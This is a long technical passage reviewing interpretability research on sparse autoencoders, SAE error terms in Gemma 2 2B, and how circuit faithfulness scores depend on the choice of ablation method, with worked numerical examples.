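| Dictionary | Training data | Features | Typically active at once | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20,000 labelled task prompts | about 500 | 3 | 1 |
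| Task SAE | 20,000 task prompts | 1,024 | under 25 | 2 |
| General-text SAE | 250 million activations from web text | 8,192 | 2–12 | 3 |

The paper shows the scores as bars without printed values. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described the task SAEs as "significantly worse, but not catastrophically bad" compared with the supervised dictionaries, and the general-text SAEs as notably worse still. In the 2025 version, they describe the task SAEs as good at both tests and the general-text SAEs as not good. At single locations, most task SAEs recovered more than 80% of the logit difference that mean ablation removes. The main tests are harder because they replace activations in several heads at once.

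The researchers suggest that task SAEs do better because their training data fits the task. But the gap may partly reflect weak general-text SAEs rather than the text they were trained on. Between 20% and 90% of the features in a general-text SAE were almost never active, and the researchers trained fewer of these SAEs because training them took more compute.

The low rank of the general-text SAEs matters because researchers usually want a dictionary that works on any text.

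### Why a good dictionary can have useless features

Makelov and colleagues say that these tests measure only "the quality of the dictionary as a whole". A low score means the dictionary fails on the task, but a high score isn't evidence about any one feature.

In their extreme example, an SAE could have a separate feature for each combination of indirect object, subject and position, about 100,000 in all. It could reconstruct every activation almost perfectly with one active feature and pass both tests. But no feature would stand for "Mary", and ablating the active feature would remove both names and their order at once.

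A second test, of control, checks whether the features separate these pieces of information. To change Mary to Mike, the researchers removed a few features from the activation and added a few that are active on the same sentence with Mike. The edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same word as it does with the whole activation from the Mike sentence swapped in. Replacing everything would trivially succeed, so the researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

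With the supervised dictionaries, replacing one feature with another gave the same prediction as the full swap more than 80% of the time. The original task SAEs could change the position and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they needed more features. General-text SAEs often needed 32 or more features, and sometimes even 32 had no clear effect.

The researchers compared these results with those from SAEs whose feature directions were frozen at their random initial values while the rest of each SAE was trained on task prompts. These frozen-decoder SAEs did much worse than ordinary task SAEs, so the learned directions did contribute to control. But the frozen-decoder SAEs did about as well as the general-text SAEs, so directions learned from web text were no more useful for control than random directions in an SAE otherwise trained on the task. The bar charts for sufficiency and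 necessity do not include this baseline.

The poor control results were partly due to the SAEs used. A follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), calls the earlier way of choosing SAEs "unfair to SAEs". The researchers trained task SAEs more carefully and tried newer designs, including top-K SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Top-K SAEs came close to the supervised dictionaries when three features were active at a time and each edit removed one feature and added one.

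The follow-up also compared 56 versions of the SAE at each location. Having few active features was a better predictor of editing success than recovering a large share of the logit difference in the reconstruction. The researchers measured editing success by how close the edited activation came to the target, which is only a proxy for the model's behaviour. Even so, the result suggests that a dictionary's sufficiency score is a poor guide to whether its features are worth ablating one at a time.

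Better SAE designs may not be enough when the SAEs are trained on general data. The 2025 version tests top-K SAEs on a small model, with both trained on the same children's stories. The prompts mention an animal and a sport that a child loves, and the edit changes one of them. Exchanging up to eight features did not match the effect of the supervised edit.

### Keeping or removing only the interpretable features

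Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the features they could interpret were the ones that mattered. For each feature, they searched for a description that matched the prompts where it was active, such as "the indirect object is Mary" or "the subject is one of these ten names".

They scored each match with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose Mary is the indirect object in 80 of the dataset's prompts, and a feature is active on 50 prompts, including 40 of those 80. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.8 and its recall is 40/80 = 0.5. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62.

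For the sufficiency test they subtracted every feature whose best F1 was below a threshold, and for the necessity test they subtracted the rest. With task SAEs and a threshold of 0.6, keeping the interpretable features often preserved much of the performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. This is better evidence for the feature descriptions than the whole-dictionary test, because it links them to the model's behaviour.

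Both versions keep the error term, so the sufficiency result shows only that the interpretable features are enough when combined with it. The features below the threshold may also contain useful information, since F1 doesn't measure how strongly a feature activates. A feature that is weakly active on every prompt but strongly active for Mary would get a low score.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced some feature strengths in the name movers' outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer. When the threshold for counting a feature as interpretable was 0.6, replacing only the interpretable features usually changed the answer to the new name, while replacing only the other features usually left the old name in place. Replacing the interpretable features worked much less well at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, but keeping only the features above 0.8 fixed was still enough to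 preserve the old name.

The difference probably arises because the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt. Whatever it contributes towards the old name works against installed features but supports features held at their original values. The highest-scoring features may therefore be sufficient to maintain an answer but not to change it.

### Features that an SAE fails to learn

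The queries of one name mover, the first head in layer 10, represent both the indirect object and the subject. Using the supervised features to ablate either name's information from these queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5. One might therefore expect an SAE trained on the queries to learn features for both sets of names.

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty. At best, 85% of names had a feature that matched them as the indirect object with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 10% as the subject. They call this feature occlusion, where an SAE learns the stronger of two concepts and largely misses the weaker one, even when both affect behaviour.

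The supervised feature vectors for indirect objects were only slightly longer than those for subjects. To test whether this difference caused the imbalance in what the SAEs learned, the researchers subtracted part of the indirect-object features from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more subject features the SAEs learned. Artificial data made from random vectors of matching lengths produced a similar imbalance, although it weakened when the researchers accepted looser matches.

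Occlusion can make single-feature ablations misleading. A researcher who ablated this SAE's features one at a time would find effects for many indirect objects but for hardly any subjects, because most subjects have no feature to ablate. The missing effects would reflect what the SAE learned rather than what the head uses, since information about the subjects is still in the activation, either in the error term or spread over features that respond mainly to other things.

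### One concept split over many features

The same queries represent the position label, which has only two values. Two features would be enough, but the task SAEs often learned ten or more. Each was active on a small group of prompts with the same position. The groups hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting.

SAEs trained from different random starting points, or on different datasets, learned position features that were more alike than chance would predict, so chance alone does not explain the splitting. The training objective can also favour it. The researchers generated points in two overlapping clusters and compared an SAE with one feature per cluster to an SAE with 1,000 randomly placed features. The larger SAE had a lower training loss at every sparsity penalty they tried, and they estimate that more data would not change this. They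 add that splitting need not be a failure, since a two-valued label may not be the most efficient description of the activations.

Over-splitting makes each feature look less important than the concept. Suppose ten features each cover a different tenth of the prompts in which the indirect object comes first, and losing the position information lowers the logit difference by 0.5. Ablating one feature then has the full effect on a tenth of these prompts and none on the rest, so the average effect is 0.05. Averaging only over prompts where the feature is active would give 0.5, but would cover only a tenth of the cases.

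An F1 threshold can exclude every feature in such a group. Each of the ten features has a precision of 1 for "the indirect object comes first" but a recall of 0.1, which gives an F1 of about 0.18. With a threshold of 0.6, the sufficiency test would remove all ten as uninterpretable and the necessity test would leave all ten in place, even though together they represent the position exactly.

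## Removing the error terms in Gemma 2 2B

Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, but Marks and colleagues did not establish what those terms contain. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* (2025) investigates this question in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. The study is a forum post by a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme of part-time research projects. The team calls the results preliminary and partial. They come from one model, and the ablation experiments cover only one task.

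The task is again agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girl that the assistants hate", which should continue with a singular verb such as "goes". The team used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and started from a circuit Marks and colleagues drew for the same task in this model. The error terms with the largest effects were at the last token, "hate". Up to layer 17, they mostly influenced the error terms of later layers. The error term at layer 17 then strongly influenced a layer-18 feature for plural subjects. From layer 18 onward, the error terms influenced no features.

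This pattern suggested that the error terms contain intermediate results from the computation of the plural-subject feature. If so, the model should work without them once that feature has its normal value.

### A ratio that breaks down on uncertain prompts

The team first had to deal with a problem in the faithfulness score, a ratio they calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Its denominator is the full model's score minus the empty circuit's. When the model hardly prefers either verb, these two scores are nearly equal, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

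Suppose a circuit has these scores on three prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 |
| B | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 |

The average over the three prompts is 1, a perfect score, even though the circuit fails on B. The model has a clear preference only on A and B, and the average over those two is 0.5. Prompt C supplies two thirds of the total, although the model has little preference there. If the circuit had scored 0.5 on C instead of 0.9, the average over all three prompts would have been 0.33.

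Similarly, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes in Gemma had an average faithfulness of 0.833 over 50,538 prompts, but many individual values were far outside the range from 0 to 1. Most of these outliers came from prompts where the full model's score was between −1 and 1. On the 16,433 prompts where that score was above 4, the circuit's average faithfulness was 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others, so even this average does not describe a typical prompt.

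Unstable ratios may not explain the whole drop. The filter also changes which sentences are in the test, and the circuit may do worse on sentences where the model is confident. Another remedy is to average the scores before dividing, which gives 4.5 / 9.2 = 0.49 in the example. Marks and colleagues averaged the metric over the dataset this way, so the result is not evidence that they overstated the faithfulness of their own circuits, and the team does not claim that they did.

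All the ablation results that follow use the filtered prompts.

### Ablating the errors and restoring features

The team set the residual-stream error terms at the last token to their averages in every layer except the last two. The rest of the model kept running, so each ablation also changed the features in later layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. The team then restored the features with the largest estimated effects, setting them to the values they have on the same prompt when nothing is ablated.

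| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The plural-subject feature at layer 18 | no improvement |
| Top 25 from layer 18 | about 0.6 |
| Top 25 from layers 18 and 19 | about 0.8–0.9 |
| Top 3 from layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

The original hypothesis failed, because restoring the plural-subject feature alone had no effect. The results still fit a looser version, in which the error terms matter because they help compute a group of features around layers 18 and 19. The results were similar when the team also ablated the error terms at the word "that" and restored features in the attention and MLP outputs.

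The experiment cannot show that the error terms act only through the restored features. The error terms could support the right verb by two routes, one through these features and one that bypasses them, with either route sufficient, as in the OR rule. Ablating the error terms would then block both routes. Restoring the features would reopen one, returning faithfulness to 1 even though the other route also operates in the unedited model. The team recognised before running the experiment that a failure to restore performance would count against the hypothesis, but success would not rule out other routes.

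Restoration also gives little information about what the ablation removed. As in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, the restored values come from an unablated run and already reflect whatever the error terms contributed. Supplying features that represent the subject's number would repair the damage whether the error terms held that number or the ablation merely gave later layers an activation they could not process. In the second case, the repair would work because the restored features bypass the computation that went wrong.

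The results depended on exempting the error terms in the last two layers from ablation. When the team also ablated the error term at layer 24, restoring features from layers up to 20 worked much less well, although restoring features from layer 21 still brought faithfulness back to 1. When they ablated the error term at layer 25, the last layer before the output, no group of features made up for the loss. The team's hypothesis was not meant to cover these two error terms, but these results show that an account based on features at layers 18 and 19 is incomplete.

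Restoring features from layer 18 onward recovered more performance when the error terms had been set to zero than when they had been replaced with their average. With the top 100 features from layers 16 to 19, faithfulness reached 1. The team had expected zeroing to do more harm, since a zero error term is further from anything the model normally produces. Zeroing did do more damage than averaging when the team restored no features.

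The team does not explain this result. The average error term, which is the same vector on every prompt, may interfere with the restored features, while a zero vector adds nothing. Zeroing the error terms might then be worse than replacing them with their average for computing the late features, but better for using those features once they are restored.

Ablating fewer error terms did not always improve faithfulness. With the top 25 features restored, faithfulness was often higher when the team set the error terms between layers 19 and 23 to their averages than when they left them alone. An unablated error term still depends on earlier activations, so if those are damaged, it may pass the damage on. Setting the term to its average would prevent this.

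### Which layers are sensitive

To find out where the error terms matter most, the team ablated them in four adjacent layers at a time and restored nothing. Using averages, they found that faithfulness was lowest when the window covered layers 14 to 17. It fell sharply when layer 14 entered the window and rose when layer 17 left it. Ablating windows that started at layer 18 or later had very little effect. This is some evidence against a separate late route through the error terms, though other parts of the model may have compensated.

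Ablating the error terms across wider windows of layers lowered faithfulness much more. Ablating them from layer 11 to layer 18 lowered it to about 0.3, and the team concludes that this is the critical range.

In windows of eight layers, removing the error terms hurt performance more than removing the ten most important features in each layer, even though the features had a larger total estimated effect. The estimates are made for one node at a time, so they miss two effects that could explain the difference. Error terms in neighbouring layers may hold redundant copies of the same information, and small disturbances may add up over eight layers until the activation is no longer usable.

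A fair comparison would need an error term made of known features, which the team points out was not available. In late layers the result was reversed, and ablating features destroyed performance while ablating error terms barely affected it.

### Damage from unnatural inputs

One explanation for the harm is that the model never normally encounters an activation without its error term. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced the residual stream of GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time, which amounts to zeroing the error term. He compared this with moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Reconstructions tend to be shorter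 vectors than the originals, but shortening the original by the same amount had almost no effect, so length was not the cause.

Gurnee and several commenters suspected that the random direction was an unfair comparison. In a space with 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2 Small's residual stream, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√768 ≈ 0.04 along any given direction, so adding it hardly changes the activation along the directions that later layers use. An SAE error of the same length can lie mostly along those directions.

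Lee and Heimersheim (2024) supported this objection in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They found that the effect of SAE errors was no longer unusually large when compared with an improved baseline. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* explains that this baseline moves the activation along the difference between two real activations. Gurnee's measurements are still valid, but they do not show that SAE errors do more damage than other realistic changes of the same size.

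A reconstruction may still be unnatural in other ways. GPT-2's output stays nearly constant when a real activation changes slightly, which researchers call a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built by adding up SAE features to match the statistics of real activations. These had no such plateaus. The result only suggests that a sum of features can lack something the model depends on, because the artificial activations were not reconstructions of particular real ones.

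The error terms in Gemma must contain something related to the subject's number, so general damage does not explain everything. When the team replaced an error term with its value from the partner sentence, where the subject's number is different, the model shifted towards the other verb. There is no reason to expect a merely unnatural activation to cause a shift towards that verb.

The error term can include part of a feature that the SAE did learn. If a plural feature should have strength 10 and the SAE gives it 9, the error term contains the missing tenth, and swapping error terms between sentences moves that tenth too. Gemma Scope's reconstructed vectors are about 10% shorter than the original activation vectors, so errors of this kind do occur.

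### Features the SAE missed

If an SAE has not learned a feature, that feature's direction remains in the error term. Engels, Smith and Tegmark, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of this in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by using a linear map to predict the error term from the original activation. If the error term is mainly a sum of missing features, the prediction should work well, because those features are directions in the activation.

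About half of the error could be predicted in this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The prediction did more than correct for reconstructions being too short, because the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. The linear part shrank as SAEs grew, which fits the idea that larger SAEs learn features that smaller ones miss. In the middle layers, the nonlinear remainder stayed about the same size as long as the number of active features did not change. The published abstract of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a category of "introduced error", which comes from the SAE rather than from the model's own representation.

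Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the linear part left about 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its features were about five percentage points easier to interpret. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both parts also affected behaviour, since adding either one back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B reduced the prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

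The agreement experiments did not separate the linear and nonlinear parts of Gemma's error terms. Adding back each part alone would help distinguish the explanations. If the linear part alone restored agreement, missing features would become a more likely explanation. If the nonlinear part alone did, the error terms might matter mainly because they keep the activation in a form that later layers can process.

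The AI Safety Camp team doubts that missing features are the main explanation. Agreement is a very common task, so it would be odd for about a dozen SAEs in successive layers all to miss the same features. This objection is weaker if the SAEs' failures are correlated, as the evidence suggests. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, and Gurnee found that a token with an unusually harmful error in one layer tended to have one in other layers too.

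SAEs can also systematically miss some useful directions, because they are trained to reproduce as much of the activation's variance as possible, and a direction with little variance can have a large effect on behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part was built from a few directions chosen for their effect on the model's output, and accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Replacing this part with the corresponding part for another concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while replacing the much larger remainder did so in 5%. The experiment did not test whether an SAE would leave the small part in its error term.

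An SAE probably also omits information spread thinly over many directions, because it would need many active features to reproduce it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised dictionary whose directions are all at right angles. If information is spread evenly over about k directions and only K features can be active, the SAE captures at most on the order of K log k / k of it. For a fixed K, this bound approaches zero as k grows. The SAE does retain a signal concentrated in one direction if the signal is strong enough.

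The error term of a well-trained SAE can contain only some of the features missing from its dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) considers a feature for labradors that is active only when a feature for dogs is active. An optimal dictionary that contains the dog feature must mix the labrador direction into it, however different the two directions are. A feature that varies a lot while the dictionary's features are off can remain in the error term. The paper reports that SAEs trained on web text violate its conditions on computer code, so the error term may contain more missing structure on text unlike the training data.

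The team also looked for combinations of features in the error terms at layer 19. Their sentences were statements by "Alice" or "Bob" about cities, and one combination was whether either the speaker is Alice or the statement is true, but not both. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, could find such combinations in the error term. Probes on the error term at first seemed to do better than probes on the whole residual stream, but this advantage disappeared in a further set of probing tasks with a better training method. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

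### Features spread over several layers

The team's preferred explanation is cross-layer superposition, an idea from researchers at Anthropic. A model might compute a feature in stages, with several layers each adding part of it to the residual stream. Until the last of these layers, the stream contains an incomplete version that the SAE at each layer may not represent as a feature. The error terms before layer 18 would then hold partial versions of the agreement features, which would explain why restoring the finished features could make up for removing them.

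This explanation must also assume that something keeps incomplete features out of the SAE's dictionary, such as a small size or a form that changes from one input to another. An incomplete feature is still a vector in the residual stream, so the SAE at that layer can otherwise learn it if it occurs often enough. Cross-layer superposition may therefore be a special case of missing features rather than an alternative explanation.

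A direct test would use a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several layers at once, with a separate direction for each feature in every layer. Finding that the agreement features already had substantial directions in the layers with important error terms would support the explanation. The team tried to train crosscoders for Gemma, but gave up before running the test because too many of the crosscoders' features were never active.

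Engels and colleagues provide indirect evidence about where error terms come from. In Gemma 2 9B, they tried to predict the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the activations that sum to the residual stream there. The reconstructions explained at most about 10% of the error, so most of it is not a simple linear function of features that SAEs have already found one step earlier. It could still come from earlier error terms, which would fit the cross-layer explanation.

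### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The same problem affects the attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025. These graphs trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but take an MLP's input and predict its output. The prediction is imperfect, so the graph includes an error node for the difference between the predicted and actual outputs.

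*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses this method and explains its main limitation. With the error nodes included, the replacement model behaves exactly like the original on the chosen prompt, but not on other prompts, because the errors are specific to that input. The error nodes are also starting points in the graph, like the input tokens. They influence features, but the graph does not show where their own values came from. The circuits of Marks and colleagues do include connections into error terms, which let the AI Safety Camp team trace a chain of them through Gemma's layers.

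Two scores measure how far a graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) credits them to Ameisen and Lindsey (2025). Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of paths from input tokens to the output that pass only through features.

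Suppose 60% of the influence on the output comes from feature A and 40% from feature B. Feature A depends only on the input tokens, but half of B's input comes from an error node. Tracing all the influence back to its starting points gives a replacement score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* calls these scores measures of sufficiency, but they involve no ablation. They divide up the influence in a graph calculated with every error node present. Even when a graph has a replacement score of 0.8, removing its error nodes can eliminate the behaviour completely if the behaviour needs both the features and the errors. In tests on 300 conversations, both scores also rose with conversation length, for reasons that remain unclear, so comparisons between short and long prompts can be misleading.

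Other 2026 studies keep the error term in place while testing features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this when it repeats its circuit tests with SAE features, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* does it in tests of in-context learning, where the model has to infer a task from examples in its prompt. On one task, ablating nine features at the last token and adding the original error back lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The error term and the remaining features were therefore not enough to keep accuracy high without those nine, but the test doesn't show whether the nine would work without the error term.

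## One circuit under different replacement values

In the Gemma experiments, setting the error terms to zero gave different results from replacing them with their averages. Test results for whole circuits also depend on the replacement value. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference when all other heads take their average values. When later researchers tested the same circuit in other ways, some scores were below zero and others were well above 100%.

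### Re-measuring the indirect-object circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. As before, they scored the circuit by its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below zero means it favours the wrong name.

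| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts ablated | Whole heads | Connections between parts | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Average over sentences with three different names | Value from one such sentence | Lower |
| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | Every position | Lower |
| Sentences in the average | Few | More | Higher |
| Order of calculation | Average, then divide | Divide on each prompt, then average | Much higher |

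Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads joined by particular connections, so ablating connections tests the description more closely than ablating heads. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection among the circuit's own heads intact, including some that the description omits. Ablating every connection outside the circuit removes those too. Miller and colleagues put the average score for this test at close to 150% in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The extra connections had evidently been weakening the preference for the right name.

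Averaging over about four prompts reproduced the published 87%, and larger samples gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, whereas an average over many only removes information. No simple correction converts one method's scores into another's. In a circuit that completes Python docstrings, for example, distinguishing between token positions lowered the score instead of raising it.

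The order of calculation matters for the same reason as in Gemma, and here some single prompts scored over 10,000%. Miller and colleagues still consider dividing first the more natural measure, because averaging first can fail when a model's preferences cancel out across prompts. GPT-2 Small almost always prefers the right name, so cancellation is not a problem here and averaging first, the original order, is safer. Looking at single prompts is still useful because, even without the outliers, scores varied so widely that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

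*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared replacement values on this circuit and on circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP-IG ranks them by gradient estimates, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. The scores below subtract the performance of an empty circuit, as in the Pythia experiments, so they are not directly comparable with the 87%. The last column uses optimal ablation, which searches for the least harmful constant replacement value.

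| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The manual circuit looks far more faithful than the Edge Pruning circuit under mean ablation, but less faithful under resample ablation. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their resample scores, whereas Wang and colleagues had tested the manual circuit with mean ablation.

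A circuit that works under one replacement value can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes docstring circuits that work when the ablated connections carry activations from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, accuracy was zero for circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, but 92% for one in Llama 3.2 1B.

### How the replacement value defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation method. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". The only useful information in one of its connections is each token's position, which is the same on every input. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with one from another input, which contains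 the same positions, so the model works without the original connection. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the connection becomes necessary.

An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on such models. The methods searched with resample ablation, but the study compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and the methods appeared to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the standard and made all three methods search over connections, each method found the circuit perfectly.

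The same thing happens with sparse features. Suppose a feature stands for "a name comes next". In general text it has strength 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.1. At the end of indirect-object prompts, its strength ranges from 9 to 11 and averages 10. A researcher ablates it on a prompt where its strength is 11.

| Replacement | New strength | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
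| Zero | 0 | 11 |
| Average over general text | 0.1 | 10.9 |
| Average over the task's prompts | 10 | 1 |
| Value from another task prompt | 9 to 11 | 0 to 2 |

Replacing the feature with zero has almost the same effect as replacing it with its average over general text. Replacing it with its average over the task's prompts leaves it nearly intact, so the feature will seem irrelevant even if the model cannot produce a name without it. "Mean ablation" is therefore ambiguous unless the dataset is specified. Miller and colleagues recommended zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for finding the one that determines which name. A commenter on their forum post pointed out that an average over web text should work as well as zero for finding the first mechanism, and they agreed.

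Features that vary within the task raise a different problem, because ablating them can supply false information as well as remove information. Suppose a feature has strength 10 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, and the two are equally common. Zeroing the feature makes the model treat every subject as singular, which is wrong for half the sentences and changes nothing for the other half. Mean ablation sets the feature to 5, a strength it never normally has. If later layers treat anything above 4 as plural, they will then treat every subject as plural.

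### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024) separate two effects of ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the harm from losing what a component represented about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the other activations and produce a state that did not occur in training.

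They start from the question of how well the model could possibly do without the component. The replacement must not depend on the input, since it would otherwise pass on some information. Among all such replacements, they choose the constant with the lowest average loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x with A set to a), M(x))]

Here A is the component, M(x) is the full model's output on input x, and L measures how far the ablated output is from M(x), for example by KL divergence. E is the average over the task's inputs. Gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, approximates a*.

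No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than a*. A random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses of the constants it might produce, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Any loss above that of a* must therefore come from the choice of replacement.

Suppose a component has the value 1 on half the inputs and 5 on the other half, and the rest of the model outputs the square of that value. The full model then outputs 1 or 25. With squared error as the loss, the four methods compare as follows.

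| Method | Replacement | Output | Average loss | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 313 | 169 |
| Resample | 1 or 5 | 1 or 25 | 288 | 144 |
| Mean | 3 | 9 | 160 | 16 |
| Optimal | about 3.6 | 13 | 144 | 0 |

The constant output with the lowest average loss is 13, which is 12 away from both 1 and 25, so the missing information accounts for a loss of 12² = 144. Zero ablation more than doubles this loss, although all four methods remove the same information.

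Li and Janson compared ablation methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their definition, spoofing accounted for almost nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation and about two thirds of the harm from mean ablation.

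The resampled values in that comparison came from unrelated prompts in the dataset. When Li and Janson instead took them from the same sentence with new, distinct names, optimal ablation's loss for the median component was 88.9% as large as the loss from resampling. The choice of input can therefore matter more than the choice between resampling and averaging. However, a matched sentence shares its template and many of its words with the original, so the loss may be low partly because the ablation never removed that shared information.

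Li and Janson also searched for circuits of 1,000 connections. The circuits they found with optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than those found with mean ablation, and 88% lower than those found with resample ablation. They then compared the best circuits from the search with the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than Wang and colleagues' circuit. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84–85% lower loss. Li and Janson argue that a circuit based on careful manual study probably contains the important parts, so the large gaps suggest that the other methods make it look worse than it is.

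This argument is more convincing for necessity than for sufficiency. In a necessity test, choosing the mildest replacement is cautious, because the remaining damage can't be attributed to a badly chosen constant. In a sufficiency test, the same choice favours the circuit, because the search tunes a constant for each part outside the circuit, and these constants may together compensate for something the circuit lacks. A constant can also supply a default answer. If nine tenths of a dataset's sentences need a plural verb, a constant that always promotes plural verbs will make the ablated component look less important than it is.

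The model's mistakes provide a check on sufficiency. GPT-2 Small chooses the wrong name on just under 1% of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used. Under optimal ablation, the manual circuit agreed with the model on virtually all the prompts the model got right, but on only 10.0% of those it got wrong. Under mean ablation, the figures were 99.5% and 15.2%. The optimal constants were trained to match the model's full output, but mistakes were so rare in the training data that the loss could be low even if the circuit didn't reproduce them.

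Resample ablation raised agreement on mistakes to 40.6%, but it lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.2%. The task has only two possible names, so a circuit that guessed would reproduce half the mistakes, and the increase may reflect noise. In a separate test with mean ablation, restoring some of the omitted heads, at 63 combinations of head and position, raised agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had a high faithfulness score even though it omitted parts that help determine the model's answer on these prompts.

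### Arguments for the other methods

Zero ablation needs no dataset and suits researchers who want to know everything a model needs to produce a behaviour from scratch. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, but they generally prefer to swap in activations from a corrupted prompt.

Their reason is that a swap is more precise than zeroing, because the second prompt determines what the swap traces. For "The Colosseum is in", a prompt about the Louvre traces the landmark, while an Italian version traces the language. Zeroing a part shows only that it matters in some way. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that together change every variable it is supposed to use.

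Resampling can push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas an average is more neutral. One circuit in Pythia 2.8B helps recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues set all activations to their averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as often as by guessing. When they instead used activations from an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because those activations supplied the wrong sport. The circuit on its own also scored zero under resampling. This does not refute the claim of the researchers who found the circuit, because they had set out to locate where recall happens, not to find everything the task needs.

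Researchers sometimes treat mean ablation as a lower-compute substitute for averaging over many resampled runs, but the two can differ. In the squaring example, the average output over resampled runs is 13, while the output for the average activation is 9.

Gao and colleagues, who averaged over the whole pretraining dataset, also argue for mean ablation. They say it leads to much more complete circuits than swapping activations between prompts, as the example of the name feature would predict.

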